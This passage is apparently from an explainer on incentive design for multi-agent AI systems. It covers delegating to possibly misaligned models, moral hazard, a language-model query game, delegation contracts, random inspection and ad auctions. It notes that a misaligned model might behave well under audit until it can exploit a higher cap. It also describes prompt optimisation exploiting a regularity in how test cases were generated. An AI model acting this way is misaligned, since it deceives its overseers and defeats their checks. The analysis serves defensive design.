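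If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, every improvement in the best-case result worsens the worst case by the same amount. Suppose that 30% need treatment and the designer will accept wrongly treating at most 10%. She should provide an attribute that isolates no more than 10% of patients. The AI can't persuade her to treat the other 90%, because at most a third of them could need it. The best case is then 0.1 and the worst −0.1. This cap makes sense for a designer who has to keep the harm below a fixed limit. A designer who cares only about the average result would instead give the AI everything useful if it is more likely than not to be aligned, and nothing otherwise.

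The designer can do better if she knows something about what the attribute can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang show that she should sometimes prefer attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can't rule it out for anyone. With 30% in need and even odds that the AI is misaligned, the best attribute proves that about 16% of patients need treatment and leaves everyone with at least a 16% chance of needing it. The best case is then 0.16 and the worst only −0.11, because even a malicious selection includes some patients who benefit. With attributes like these, the AI is worth consulting until the probability of misalignment reaches about 71% rather than 50%.

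This advice conflicts with the remedy for lossy hand-offs, which was to pass on fuller records. Extra context helps a component that shares the receiver's goal, but it gives a component with an opposing goal more ways to mislead. The insurer could give its own summariser the complete policy file while letting an outside vendor's model reopen only one refused claim in ten.

The model includes only two kinds of AI, one whose objective matches the designer's and one whose objective is the exact opposite. Most vendors' systems are probably somewhere in between, like the assistant that aims for £100 too much, but Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. They also consider only one round of decisions. An insurer that audits some of the reopened claims every month could raise or lower the cap as it learns how the vendor's model behaves, although a misaligned model might then behave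 well until the cap was high enough to exploit.

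## Paying for effort that benefits the next component

The vendor of the insurer's summariser charges a fixed price per summary, so it saves money when its model reads less. Suppose reading a policy's endorsements costs the vendor 2p per claim and saves the insurer 16p in wrong payments. The reading is worth doing, but the vendor would bear the cost and the insurer would get the benefit. The insurer sees only the finished summary, so this is a case of hidden action.

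### Why sharing the output is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give the vendor a share of the result. Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why shares fail when several parties contribute. Each member i of a team chooses an effort e_i at a private cost c_i(e_i), and together they produce an output Y(e₁, …, e_n). Everyone can see the output, but nobody can see the others' efforts. More effort from member i is worth its cost to the team as long as

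∂Y/∂e_i > c_i′(e_i).

A member who receives a share α_i of the output compares α_i ∂Y/∂e_i with the same cost, and so stops too early unless α_i = 1, meaning that the member receives the full value of any extra output. If the shares add up to the whole output, only one member can have this full incentive, and the others then have none. Holmström proved that more elaborate sharing rules generally fail too, as long as they pay out exactly what the team produces.

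For example, suppose each unit of a vendor's effort adds £10 to the output, and e units cost the vendor e²/2 pounds. With two vendors, the surplus is largest when each supplies 10 units, which produces £200 at a total cost of £100. If they split the output equally, each earns £5 per unit and stops at 5 units, so the surplus falls from £100 to £75. Five vendors with equal shares would supply 2 units each, for a surplus of £90 out of a possible £250.

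An outside party can restore the incentive by absorbing the difference between what the team produces and what its members receive. It could pay each of the two vendors £100 if the output reaches £200, and otherwise pay nothing and keep the output. A vendor that slackens then loses its whole payment. The two vendors couldn't enforce this penalty on their own, because if the output came to £190 they would rather split it than throw it away. But the scheme has a second equilibrium in which neither vendor works, since a vendor with an idle partner would have to spend £200 on effort to earn £100.

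The outsider could instead pay each vendor the full value of the output and charge each a fixed fee of £100. Each vendor then does best by supplying 10 units, whatever the other does, and the outsider breaks even. But each further pound of output costs the outsider £2 and brings in only £1, so the outsider gains if the team does badly and would be a poor choice of auditor.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

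Dane Malenfant built a text game around this problem for *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a 2026 preprint. Two agents each have a case with four options. They can see what each option is worth. One option per case is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. The right choice is the most valuable safe option. After reading their cases, the agents go through three stages.

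1. **Query.** Each agent either answers an easy question about its own case, for a reward of 0.35, or pays 0.10 to learn the unsafe option in the other's case.
2. **Warning.** An agent that has queried can post an anonymous note naming the unsafe option.
3. **Decision.** Each agent reads the notes and chooses an option for its own case. A right choice earns 0.15, and if both agents choose correctly, each receives another 0.50.

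In one of Malenfant's examples, the options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first is unsafe. An agent with a warning picks the option worth 8, while an agent without one would naturally pick the 13. The agent's payoffs below assume that warnings are accurate and that agents without one pick the unsafe option.

| | Other agent queries | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
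| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The agents are in equilibrium if both query or if neither does, but not querying is safer. An agent gains by querying only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will query too. If the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents still do better when both query than when neither does, but each could gain by leaving the querying to the other.

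At the standard query cost of 0.10, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded in every game. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 77.8% of games, Muse Spark 1.1 in 22.2% and Fable 5 in none. Agents acting at random succeeded in 11.7%. Incentives don't explain all of these failures, because fewer than half of the Muse and Fable agents completed every stage in the required format. At a cost of 0.20, Sol agents still queried 77.8% of the time, even though each had a private reason not to. At 0.40, querying no longer benefits even the pair, and Sol's query rate fell to 4.4%.

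Larger teams make the coordination problem worse. With ten agents, each agent would have to expect every other agent to query with a probability of almost 99%. Opus's query rate fell from 90% with two agents to 14.7% with ten, and none of its teams of ten succeeded. Sol's rate fell only to 96%, and its teams of ten succeeded 68.9% of the time, close to the 66% expected if each agent independently made the right choice 96% of the time.

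### Models that understood the payoffs and queried anyway

In the full game, an agent's choice depends partly on what it expects of its partner. Malenfant removed this uncertainty in a second experiment by scripting the partner, so that a query always led to success and its absence to failure. The agent under test gets the 0.15 for its own decision either way. The team reward is worth 1 in total, and the agent receives a share α of it. With a query cost of k, the agent earns

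0.15 + α − k if it queries, and 0.15 + 0.35 if it doesn't.

The agent therefore gains from querying only if its share α exceeds 0.35 + k, which is 0.45 when the query cost k is 0.10. An agent with a share of 0.40 earns 0.45 by querying and 0.50 by answering its own question, so it loses 0.05 by querying. If it doesn't query, the team loses 0.55, which is the reward of 1 that the query would produce minus the 0.10 query cost and the 0.35 forgone.

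Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs and many shares. With a query cost of 0.10, Sol began to query more often than not at a share of 0.438, Opus at 0.421 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, at 0.474. Over all nine costs, the average distance from the predicted boundary was 0.013 for Sol, 0.030 for Opus and 0.024 for Nemotron. The table shows how often each model queried.

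| Model | All decisions where querying loses | Querying loses 0.05 | Querying makes no difference | Querying gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Opus fits the theory less well than its small error suggests. It mostly stopped querying when it stood to lose 0.05, but queried more often when it stood to lose more. Muse and Fable never queried less than 50% of the time, so they have no boundary to measure. All five models answered at least 99.7% of questions about the payoffs correctly, so bad arithmetic did not cause these results. Opus, Muse and Fable often wrote that answering their own question had the higher payoff, then chose to query to keep the other agent from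 an unsafe choice. These explanations may not reflect what caused their choices.

The prompt gave the models both payoffs and told them to pursue their own, so the precision of Sol and Nemotron is evidence that they follow such an instruction, not that they want the reward. The results also depend heavily on the setting. Fable queried in 99% of all scripted decisions but in only 5.6% of decisions in the full game at a cost of 0.15. Still, the models that disregarded their private payoff were the better teammates in this experiment. A designer who tells each component to maximise its own score may create a moral hazard.

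### A prompt optimiser that made the query unnecessary

Malenfant also tried to improve the agents with GEPA, a program that shows a model scored records of its own games and asks it to write better instructions. GEPA raised Muse's team success from 22.2% to 100%, but the query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In three separate runs, GEPA arrived at the same rule of assuming that the most valuable option is unsafe and taking the next one. The rule works because Malenfant's case generator always made the most valuable option the unsafe one. An agent that follows it also has time to answer its own question, so it earns 1.00 per game instead of the 0.55 from querying.

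Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed the cases. The table shows team success. Its last row is for CREDIT, a method Malenfant devised in response.

| Prompts | Most valuable option unsafe | Unsafe option unrelated to value | Least valuable option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, original prompt | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Muse, GEPA | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Opus, the GEPA prompt that always queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
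| Opus, the two GEPA prompts that rarely query | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Muse, CREDIT | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, Muse's GEPA prompts failed because they led to choices other than the most valuable option, which was now safe. They never led to an unsafe choice.

If the regularity were certain to last, an engineer would want the system to use the shortcut and save the effort of querying, just as the insurer's decider could learn which months' policies include the endorsement. The shortcut is risky when the regularity might change, because the success rate doesn't show what the system depends on. Opus's three GEPA prompts all scored 100% in the original game, and only the query rate or a change in the cases would have distinguished the robust one from the other two.

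### Rewarding a query for what it changes

CREDIT tries to reward queries only when they improve the outcome. For every game, it creates four versions that look the same to the agents but have different hidden facts. In each of the two cases, either of the two most valuable options can be the unsafe one. No rule based on visible values can succeed in all four. As with learned local rewards, the method then replays the rest of the game both ways and compares the scores:

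value of the query = score with the query − best score without it.

The score includes the query cost and the forgone 0.35. A query earns credit only if the agent queries in all four versions. The credit is the query's lowest value across the four, or zero if that value is negative. Training covers the decision to query first, then writing the warning, then using it, and finally all three together. GEPA still writes the candidate prompts.

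Compared with ordinary GEPA, the method increased the flow of useful warnings in all five models Malenfant tried. Muse and Opus reached 100% team success in all three kinds of cases. A small open model, OLMo-7B, improved from 2.9% to 42.2% in the original cases. The model queried 99% of the time, so most of its remaining failures came from how it wrote or used the warnings.

It is less clear that the credit for causal contribution produced these gains. The credit is based on the query's lowest value, which is a very strict test. If both agents query and choose correctly, the team's average score is 0.55. If one skips the query, the score falls to 0.20 when the other guesses wrong but rises to 0.775 when the other guesses right. The lowest value of the query is therefore 0.55 − 0.775 = −0.225, and the credit is zero. All three of Opus's final prompts met the stopping rule with no credit, so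 their success must come from something else, such as the matched versions, the staged training or Opus's own ability.

The prompts can also lead to unnecessary queries. When the unsafe option was also the least valuable, nobody needed a warning, yet Opus still queried every time. The matched versions also require a developer who can alter the hidden facts, which is easy in a game. The insurer could do something similar by adding or removing the endorsement in old policy files without changing the customers' claims.

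The preprint has a single author, Malenfant, and uses an artificial game with a fixed price for information, one relevant fact per case and a one-line warning. Nobody has shown that agents in a working system skip checks that take effort for the same reason.

### Contracts that pay for results

In the model that Sreenivas and Larson develop in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the buyer pays the seller a share α of the value of the output. The seller then secretly picks a language model and the number of tokens x to spend. The accuracy of the output is

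q(x) = M(1 − e^(−rx)),

where M is the model's maximum accuracy and r measures how quickly accuracy approaches it. If a token costs c, the seller adds tokens until the last one earns only what it costs, which happens when αMr·e^(−rx) = c. Writing τ for c/(Mr), the resulting accuracy is M(1 − τ/α). A share below τ buys nothing. The buyer keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is greatest when α = √τ.

The seller, choosing between two models, switches to the better one only when the share reaches a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to two small Llama models on mathematics problems, set the larger model's price per token at four times the smaller's, and predicted that the seller would switch at a share of 36.7%. The table is calculated from their fitted figures, assuming the buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at 1.

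| Seller's share | Model used | Accuracy | Left for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 1 billion parameters | 43% | 37 |
| 30% | 1 billion parameters | 47% | 33 |
| 36.7% | 3 billion parameters | 70% | 45 |

A buyer who raises the share from 13.7% to 30% pays more than twice as much but gains only four points of accuracy, because the seller keeps using the small model. Raising the share further to 36.7% adds another 23 points. A buyer who tried only the first increase might conclude that paying for results doesn't work.

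Sreenivas and Larson tested the predictions by replacing the seller with a learning algorithm that tried different models and token budgets and kept the most profitable. It learned to switch at a share of 40.9%. For most pairs of models, the learned and predicted thresholds were within about 15% of each other, and where the theory predicted no switch, the algorithm found none. Because the algorithm was built to maximise its payoff, the result supports the calculation for a profit-seeking vendor but is weak evidence of how a language model would respond to such a contract. The theory also assumes that the buyer can measure accuracy for free and that both sides know the seller's costs.

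*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) drops the assumption about costs. The seller has several models to choose from and may secretly substitute a cheaper one. The buyer pays according to the measured quality of the text, for example with a bonus for passing a threshold. Designing such a contract is closely related to designing a statistical test that distinguishes the strong model's output from that of the cheaper ones.

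Suppose the strong model's texts pass a quality check 90% of the time and the cheap model's 50%, and the strong model costs 4p more per text. A bonus B for each text that passes makes the strong model worth using if (0.9 − 0.5)B is at least 4p. The bonus must therefore be at least 10p, which costs the buyer an average of 9p per text. If the strong model passed only 60% of the time and the cheap one still passed 50%, the bonus would have to be at least 40p and the average payment would be 24p. The buyer pays less for good work when the check better distinguishes the two models. If the buyer knows only that the cost difference is at most 6p, a 15p bonus is enough at the original pass rates, whatever the actual difference.

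A vendor may also supply the model itself. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) considers a firm that pays an agent to collect training data and build a classifier. The firm can't see how many examples the agent collects, and it has little data to test the classifier with. The paper proves that paying in proportion to measured accuracy secures at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the firm could get if it saw everything. The firm needs only one test example, as long as the agent can't see it in advance. This is because an agent that maximises its average payment cares only about the classifier's expected accuracy, which a single random example measures without bias.

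Suppose a perfect classifier is worth £1 million, the best achievable accuracy is 90%, each example costs 50p to collect, and n examples leave the classifier 1/√n short of the best accuracy. A firm with full information would order 10,000 examples and gain £885,000. Under the contract in the proof, the firm pays the agent 29.6% of the classifier's measured value. The agent collects 4,444 examples, and the firm keeps £623,000, or 70% of the full-information gain. A share of only 1.5% would leave the firm with about £847,000. As long as data is cheap, the firm can set the larger share without knowing the cost of an example or the best achievable accuracy, but a firm that knows both should use them to choose the share.

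With a single test example, the agent would receive either £296,000 or nothing. A small supplier might reasonably refuse those terms, so a firm would want a larger test set even though the theorem doesn't require one. A vendor that buys part of its work from another firm also has to pass some of its share on to that firm.

### Inspecting at random

A cheap check may not distinguish good work from bad. Code can compile and still have security holes, and having an expert read it costs money. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies contracts in which the buyer first gets a free signal of the work's quality and can then pay for a second opinion. The contract states which free signals will lead the buyer to get a second opinion, and how much the buyer will pay the worker in each case.

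In one of the paper's examples, an agent can do careful work at a cost of 1 or careless work for free. Careful work is worth 2 to the buyer, and careless work is worth nothing. The free signal is useless here, but an inspection, which costs 1, reveals which kind of work the agent did. If the buyer always inspects, it has to pay 1 for the inspection and a bonus of 1, so it gains nothing, even though careful work creates a surplus of 1.

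Random inspection looks like the natural solution. If the buyer inspects with probability p and pays a bonus of 1/p for passing, the agent's average reward is the same as if the buyer always inspected and paid a bonus of 1.

| Probability of inspection | Bonus for passing | Average bonus | Average inspection cost | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
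| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

However rarely the buyer inspects, it could do slightly better by inspecting less often and paying more. But if it never inspected, the agent would have no incentive, so there is no best contract. This means the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits to its best plan and the other responds to it. Garbuz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever inspections cost money and the best contract with free inspections would have to use them.

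The contracts near the limit are also impractical. The agent almost never gets paid, and the buyer must be able to afford an enormous bonus. Garbuz and colleagues show that either of two restrictions guarantees that a best contract exists. One is that inspection may reduce the payment but never increase it, as when a review uncovers a security hole. The other is that the buyer can't commit to a probability of inspection. The agent then believes the buyer might inspect only if the buyer would be equally well off either way, which rules out a bonus of 100 that the buyer would rather avoid paying.

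Random inspection can still save money under these restrictions. In a second example, the best contract without randomness costs the buyer 6.6 on average, including 0.6 for inspections. If inspections can only reduce the payment, inspecting 62.5% of the relevant cases lowers the average cost to 6.375. If the buyer can't commit to a probability, the best inspection rate is 52.5% and the average cost is 6.315.

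The insurer's software can draw the cases to inspect and log the draws, so the insurer could make the kind of commitment that leads to the problem in the table. Capping the bonus would solve it. If the bonus in the first example is capped at 20, the best policy is to inspect 5% of the work and pay 20 for each pass. Choosing which signals to inspect is harder. If the choice isn't randomized, the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to solve every large case, but it becomes manageable if the agent has only a few ways to cut corners.

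### What a payment means inside one owner's system

When components belong to the same owner, the developer rewards each one during training with credit for some or all of the team's score, not with money. Unlike money split among a team, these credits don't have to add up to the total, so the developer can credit every component with the team's full score. This gives each component the full incentive to raise that score, without needing an outside party to make up the difference.

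In Malenfant's game with a query cost of 0.20, two agents that both query earn 0.45 each, but either could earn 0.50 by letting only the other query. If the developer instead credits both with the team's average score, neither gains by skipping its query, because that lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.15. The agents can still get stuck, like the summariser and the decider in the example with warnings. If neither queries, the score is 0.35, and it falls to 0.15 if only one of them starts querying.

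A shared score also rewards components for results they had no part in. Suppose a checker looks up the policy file for each of the 1,190 claims whose paragraphs don't mention the exclusion, at a cost of 5% of an average wrong payment. Under a shared score, the checker gets the same credit for a correct payment whether or not its work made a difference. A "difference reward" subtracts from the shared score what the system would have scored without the check. In units of an average wrong payment, the checker then gets −0.05 for each of the 1,000 valid claims and 0.95 for each of the other 190, or about 0.11 on average. CREDIT's rule of taking the lowest value would give the check no credit, because the check is worthless whenever the policy has no endorsement. A developer who has realistic claims to train on would do better with the average.

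After training, a payment exists only as words in a prompt, unless the developer uses the results to retrain or replace the component. Sol and Nemotron acted on such words, but Fable mostly ignored them. An owner who can write a payoff into a prompt can also write a direct instruction, or have the software look up the policy file automatically. Stating prices is more useful when the owner can't tell in advance which checks will be worthwhile. A component that is told the price of a search and the cost of a wrong decision can weigh them for each claim, but the owner needs tests to confirm that it does.

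## Auctions in which the first stage sets the information for the second

Payments can affect the information a downstream component receives as well as the effort put into an upstream one. Advertising in AI assistants is an example. In ChatGPT, a second-price auction weighted by relevance determines which ads appear below a response, according to *CHO-Bench* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search engine, has experimented with sponsored follow-up questions.

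*Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang, 2025) analyses a system in which an assistant suggests a follow-up question to the user before the platform auctions one advertising slot. The user's response gives everyone more information about what the user wants. The platform can choose the question and the ad together in a single "end-to-end" mechanism, or it can hold a separate auction for each. Separate auctions are simpler to build, but they can lose almost all of the value.

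### Second-price and VCG payments

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two advertisers bid 10 and 7 dollars for a slot, the first wins and pays 7. The winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so bidding less than the slot is worth can't save a bidder money and may lose it a slot it could have won at a price it was willing to pay. Bidding more may win it the slot for more than the slot is worth. Each bidder therefore does best to bid its true value, whatever the others do.

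The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism applies the same idea to any joint decision. Participants report how much each outcome is worth to them, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant pays the amount by which their presence reduces the total value the others get. In the auction above, the second bidder would have got a slot worth 7 without the winner but gets nothing, so the winner pays 7.

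### The running-shoes example

Suppose a user asks an assistant about running shoes. The user runs on either trails or roads and is either experienced or a beginner, and all four combinations are equally likely. One shop sells professional trail shoes and earns 50 dollars from a sale. Another sells road shoes for beginners and earns 30 dollars. Each shop's conversion rate, the probability that its ad leads to a sale, depends on the user. The trail shop's rate is 0.9 for experienced trail runners, so showing the ad to one of them is worth 45 dollars to the shop.

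| User | Value to the trail shop | Value to the road shop |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced trail runner | 45 | 0 |
| Beginner trail runner | 15 | 0 |
| Experienced road runner | 0 | 12 |
| Beginner road runner | 0 | 24 |

The assistant can offer the user one of two suggestions to click: "I am looking for trail running shoes" (the terrain question) or "I am an experienced trail runner" (the targeted question). Whether the user clicks is visible to everyone and shows whether the statement is true.

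After the terrain question, half of the users click, and the slot is then worth an average of 30 to the trail shop. The other half don't click, and the slot is then worth an average of 18 to the road shop. Welfare is the value of the ad to the advertiser that shows it, before payments. If the slot always goes to the shop that values it more, expected welfare is ½ · 30 + ½ · 18 = 24.

After the targeted question, a quarter of users click, and the slot is worth 45 to the trail shop. For the other users, it is worth 5 to the trail shop and 12 to the road shop, so expected welfare is ¼ · 45 + ¾ · 12 = 20.25. With no question, the trail shop would always get the slot, for a welfare of 15. Knowing everything about the user would give 24, the same as the terrain question, because the terrain alone determines which shop should have the slot.

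### One mechanism for both stages

In the end-to-end mechanism, each advertiser reports only its base value, which is what it earns from a sale. The platform already has the conversion rates. It uses the reports to calculate the expected welfare of every question, asks the best one, and gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest expected value after the user responds. It charges VCG payments that cover both the choice of question and the allocation of the slot.

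To see why the mechanism is truthful, write advertiser i's expected utility as

(i's true value from the plan + the others' reported value from the plan) − W₋ᵢ,

where W₋ᵢ is the most that the others could get if i took no part. Nothing that i reports can change W₋ᵢ, so i wants the plan that makes the bracket as large as possible. The mechanism maximises the same sum, except that it uses i's reported value in place of the true one. An honest report therefore leads it to the plan that is best for i.

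Bhawalkar and colleagues show that this payment has two parts. Let SW₋ᵢ(ℓ) be the expected welfare after question ℓ if i can't have the slot, and let ℓ* be the question that the mechanism asks. Then i pays

(max over ℓ of SW₋ᵢ(ℓ) − SW₋ᵢ(ℓ*)) + the expected second price when i wins.

The first part charges i for steering the platform away from the question that would have suited the others best. The second part is the usual price of the slot.

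In the running-shoes example, both shops pay nothing, because each is the only bidder that wants the slot when it wins, and its rival would do equally well under either question. Both parts of the payment appear when there are three advertisers: a trail shop that values trail runners at 40, a coaching app that values beginners at 20, and a race organiser that values experienced runners at 20. A question about terrain gives a welfare of ½ · 40 + ½ · 10 = 25, while a question about experience gives 20, so the platform asks about terrain. Without the trail shop, the other two would get 20 from the experience question but only 10 from the terrain question. The trail shop therefore pays 10 for its effect on the question. It also pays a second price of 10 in the half of cases where it wins, which averages 5. Its total payment averages 15, and its value from the slot averages 20.

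### A separate auction for each stage

In the modular design, advertisers first bid on each possible question. The platform asks the question with the highest total bid and charges each advertiser for the harm its bids do to the others. After the user responds, the platform runs a second-price auction for the slot.

Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that this design has a natural equilibrium. In the slot auction, every advertiser bids its true value, because no other bid would do better, whatever happened earlier. It can then calculate its expected surplus from the slot after each question, where surplus is the slot's value to the advertiser minus the price when it wins. The question auction is also a VCG mechanism, so the advertiser does best to bid that expected surplus.

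This works well for running shoes. The trail shop expects a surplus of 15 after the terrain question and the road shop expects 9, for a total of 24. The targeted question gets 11.25 from the trail shop and only 5.25 from the road shop, which would have to pay 5 each time it won. The platform again asks about terrain. (Bhawalkar and colleagues illustrate the payment rules with other bids, under which the targeted question wins, but those bids are not the equilibrium ones.)

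Suppose there is also a department store that values trail runners at 28 and road runners at 17, slightly less than the specialists' averages of 30 and 18. The platform can ask about terrain or about the user's favourite colour, which does not help predict what they will buy.

| | Terrain question | Colour question |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 24 | 22.5 |
| Average price of the slot | 22.5 | 15 |
| Total surplus, and so total bids | 1.5 | 7.5 |

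After the terrain question, a specialist wins the slot but pays nearly its full value to that specialist. After the colour question, the department store wins a slot worth 22.5 to it on average and pays only 15, because neither specialist can tell whether the user is one of its customers. The colour question therefore attracts five times as much in bids, although it creates less value.

The total bid for a question always equals its welfare minus the expected price of the slot. The platform receives that price but doesn't bid, so this part of the welfare doesn't affect which question is chosen. The platform also earns less as a result. It receives 16.5 (1.5 from the question auction and 15 from the slot), compared with 22.5 under the end-to-end mechanism. It could make every total equal to welfare by adding its expected revenue from the slot to the bids. But to calculate that revenue it needs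 the advertisers' base values, the same information that the end-to-end mechanism collects.

### A loss without limit

The loss in the department store example is small, but Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy, the best achievable welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium, has no upper bound for this design. They construct the following family of cases, in which even the natural equilibrium yields low welfare.

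1. There are m equally likely types of user and m advertisers, each with a base value of 1. For every type of user, one advertiser has a conversion rate of 1 and a close rival has a rate of 1 − δ. All the others have a rate of zero.
2. Each advertiser is the best match for one type. Advertiser 1 is also the close rival for two other types, advertiser 2 for none, and everyone else for one.
3. One question reveals the user's type. The best match then always gets the slot, so welfare is 1. But it pays 1 − δ and keeps only δ, so the total of all the bids for this question is δ.
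4. The other question reveals nothing. Advertiser 1 then has the highest expected value, at (3 − 2δ)/m, and the next highest is (2 − δ)/m. Advertiser 1 wins the slot and keeps the difference, (1 − δ)/m, so it bids that amount. Nobody else bids.
5. If δ is small enough, for instance 1/m², then (1 − δ)/m is greater than δ. The platform asks the useless question, and welfare is (3 − 2δ)/m instead of 1.

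With 30 types and δ = 1/900, the figures are as follows.

| | Revealing question | Useless question |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1 | 0.100 |
| Average price of the slot | 0.999 | 0.067 |
| Total bids for the question | 0.001 | 0.033 |

The useless question gets about 30 times as much in bids and leads to a tenth of the welfare. With 300 types and δ = 1/90,000, welfare would fall to about a hundredth.

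Giving the slot to advertiser 1 is the best possible decision after the useless question, because advertiser 1 has a 10% chance of a sale and no other advertiser has more than 7%. If the user is of type 7, the slot would have been worth ten times as much to advertiser 7, but neither the platform nor advertiser 7 can tell the user's type. No other rule for allocating the slot could do better, because the response to the useless question is a garbling of the response to the revealing one.

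This loss depends on holding the auctions in sequence. In a single auction for ranked ad positions, with programs bidding for the advertisers, the price of anarchy is at most 2 under VCG payments, according to *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026). The sponsored-questions theorem also describes a worst case, which requires an advertiser with broad appeal and close competition once the user's type is known. Bhawalkar and colleagues have no data on how often real markets meet these conditions.

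### Other payment rules, and bids placed by the platform

Changing the payments for the question doesn't help. Bhawalkar and colleagues consider a first-price rule, under which only the highest single bidder for the winning question pays its bid, and an all-pay rule, under which everyone who bid for the winning question pays. Under both rules, the question with the highest total bid still wins, and ties go to the useless question.

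With 30 types of user, suppose that 29 advertisers each bid their full surplus from the revealing question, which is about 0.00004. Advertiser 1 then needs to bid only 0.00107 for the useless question to match their total, and it gains about 0.033. None of the others can change the question without paying more than the change is worth to it. (The published proof has advertiser 1 bid slightly more than this. It could then save money by bidding less, but the corrected bid gives the same result.)

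Bidding in the separate auctions is also hard for advertisers, because a question's value to one advertiser depends on the values of all its rivals, which it can't see. The value may also depend on the conversation so far. For example, a question about trails is worth more to a seller of professional shoes if the user has already mentioned running marathons.

The platform could spare the advertisers this work by collecting their base values and calculating their bids for each question, but they would then have a reason to lie. In the department store example, suppose the trail shop reports a base value of 75 instead of 50. The platform then calculates that the slot is worth an average of 22.5 to the trail shop after the colour question, the same as to the store. It therefore predicts that the store will pay 22.5 for the slot, and lowers the store's bid for the colour question from 7.5 to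 zero. The terrain question wins, and the trail shop pays nothing for it. In half of the cases the trail shop gets a slot worth 30 for 28, so it gains 1 on average, whereas it would have gained nothing by telling the truth.

The lie works because the trail shop's report affects the bid the platform places for its rival. If the store's bid had stayed at 7.5, the trail shop would have owed 7 for a question worth only 1 to it. Here the lie leads to the better question, but the platform would be choosing questions based on false figures.

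Bhawalkar and colleagues prove the same point with a different example, but it doesn't quite fit their model. In their example, one advertiser's average conversion rate is 0.3 under one question and 1 under the other. These figures should be equal, because a question that only reveals information about users can't change the average. The department store example meets this condition, so their conclusion still holds.

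### When the seller decides how much to learn

In the department store example, the advertisers avoid information that would make them compete, but a seller can have the opposite problem. *Ads in Conversations* (Banchio, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) studies a platform that learns about a user during a conversation and decides when to auction the ad slot. Advertisers can check which auction format the platform uses, but not whether it timed the auction as promised.

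Suppose two advertisers each value a click at 1, and each has an even chance of being a good match for the user. If the platform runs a second-price auction immediately, both bid ½ for the slot, so revenue and welfare are both ½. If it first finds out who is a good match, the slot goes to a good match if there is one, and welfare rises to ¾. But the winner has a competitor only when both are good matches, so revenue falls to ¼, and the platform earns more by selling before it learns who is a good match.

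In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the platform's revenue depends on finding a good match. The platform therefore waits as long as it can, and the slot goes to the right advertiser. But advertisers who expect little competition bid less, and Banchio and colleagues show that revenue can be far lower than in the second-price auction. With well-chosen minimum bids, the first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction.

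A question auction would work well in this example. The advertisers' total surplus is ½ if the platform learns about the user and zero if it doesn't, so they would bid for the informative question. Information removes competitors here but creates them in the department store example. Neither the advertisers nor the platform will reliably choose the right question, because each considers only its own share of the value.

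### What the sponsored-questions model leaves out

The model's welfare measure includes only the slot's value to advertisers, though a user may find one question helpful and another intrusive. The terrain question beats the targeted one by only 3.75, so if it wasted user time worth more than that, the targeted question would be better overall. The end-to-end mechanism could account for this by adding an estimate of the user's benefit to the total it maximises, and it would remain truthful as long as the advertisers' reports didn't affect the estimate. Bhawalkar and colleagues don't claim that policies or regulations would permit sponsored questions, and they point out that most popular search engines promise to keep commercial interests out of their suggested queries.

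The auction also has only one slot. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) shows that VCG payments can be truthful and efficient when an assistant places several ads in one segment of text and the mechanism decides how many to include. That result covers the choice of ads but doesn't extend to choosing which question to ask first.

A third simplification is that everybody knows the conversion rates. A shop that has sold trail shoes for years probably knows better than the platform how many beginners buy them. The end-to-end mechanism would then have to elicit the shop's information as well as its base value, which is harder.

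### Paying for information with data that arrives later

*Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who have private information about both their own preferences and a state of the world that affects everyone. It proves that a mechanism based only on reports can't always lead to the efficient outcome, because deterring lies about preferences requires one form of payment, deterring lies about the state requires another, and in some cases no payment rule has both forms.

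The proposed remedy is to wait for data before settling the payments. The mechanism still chooses the outcome from the reports, but it calculates each participant's VCG payment from what it later observes about the state. A false report about the state can then affect a participant's payment only by changing the outcome. Since honest reports lead to the outcome with the highest total utility, nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. This result holds exactly when the mechanism eventually observes the true state, or when it has an estimate that is right on average and everyone's utility is linear in the state. Otherwise truthfulness is only approximate, and the approximation improves with better data.

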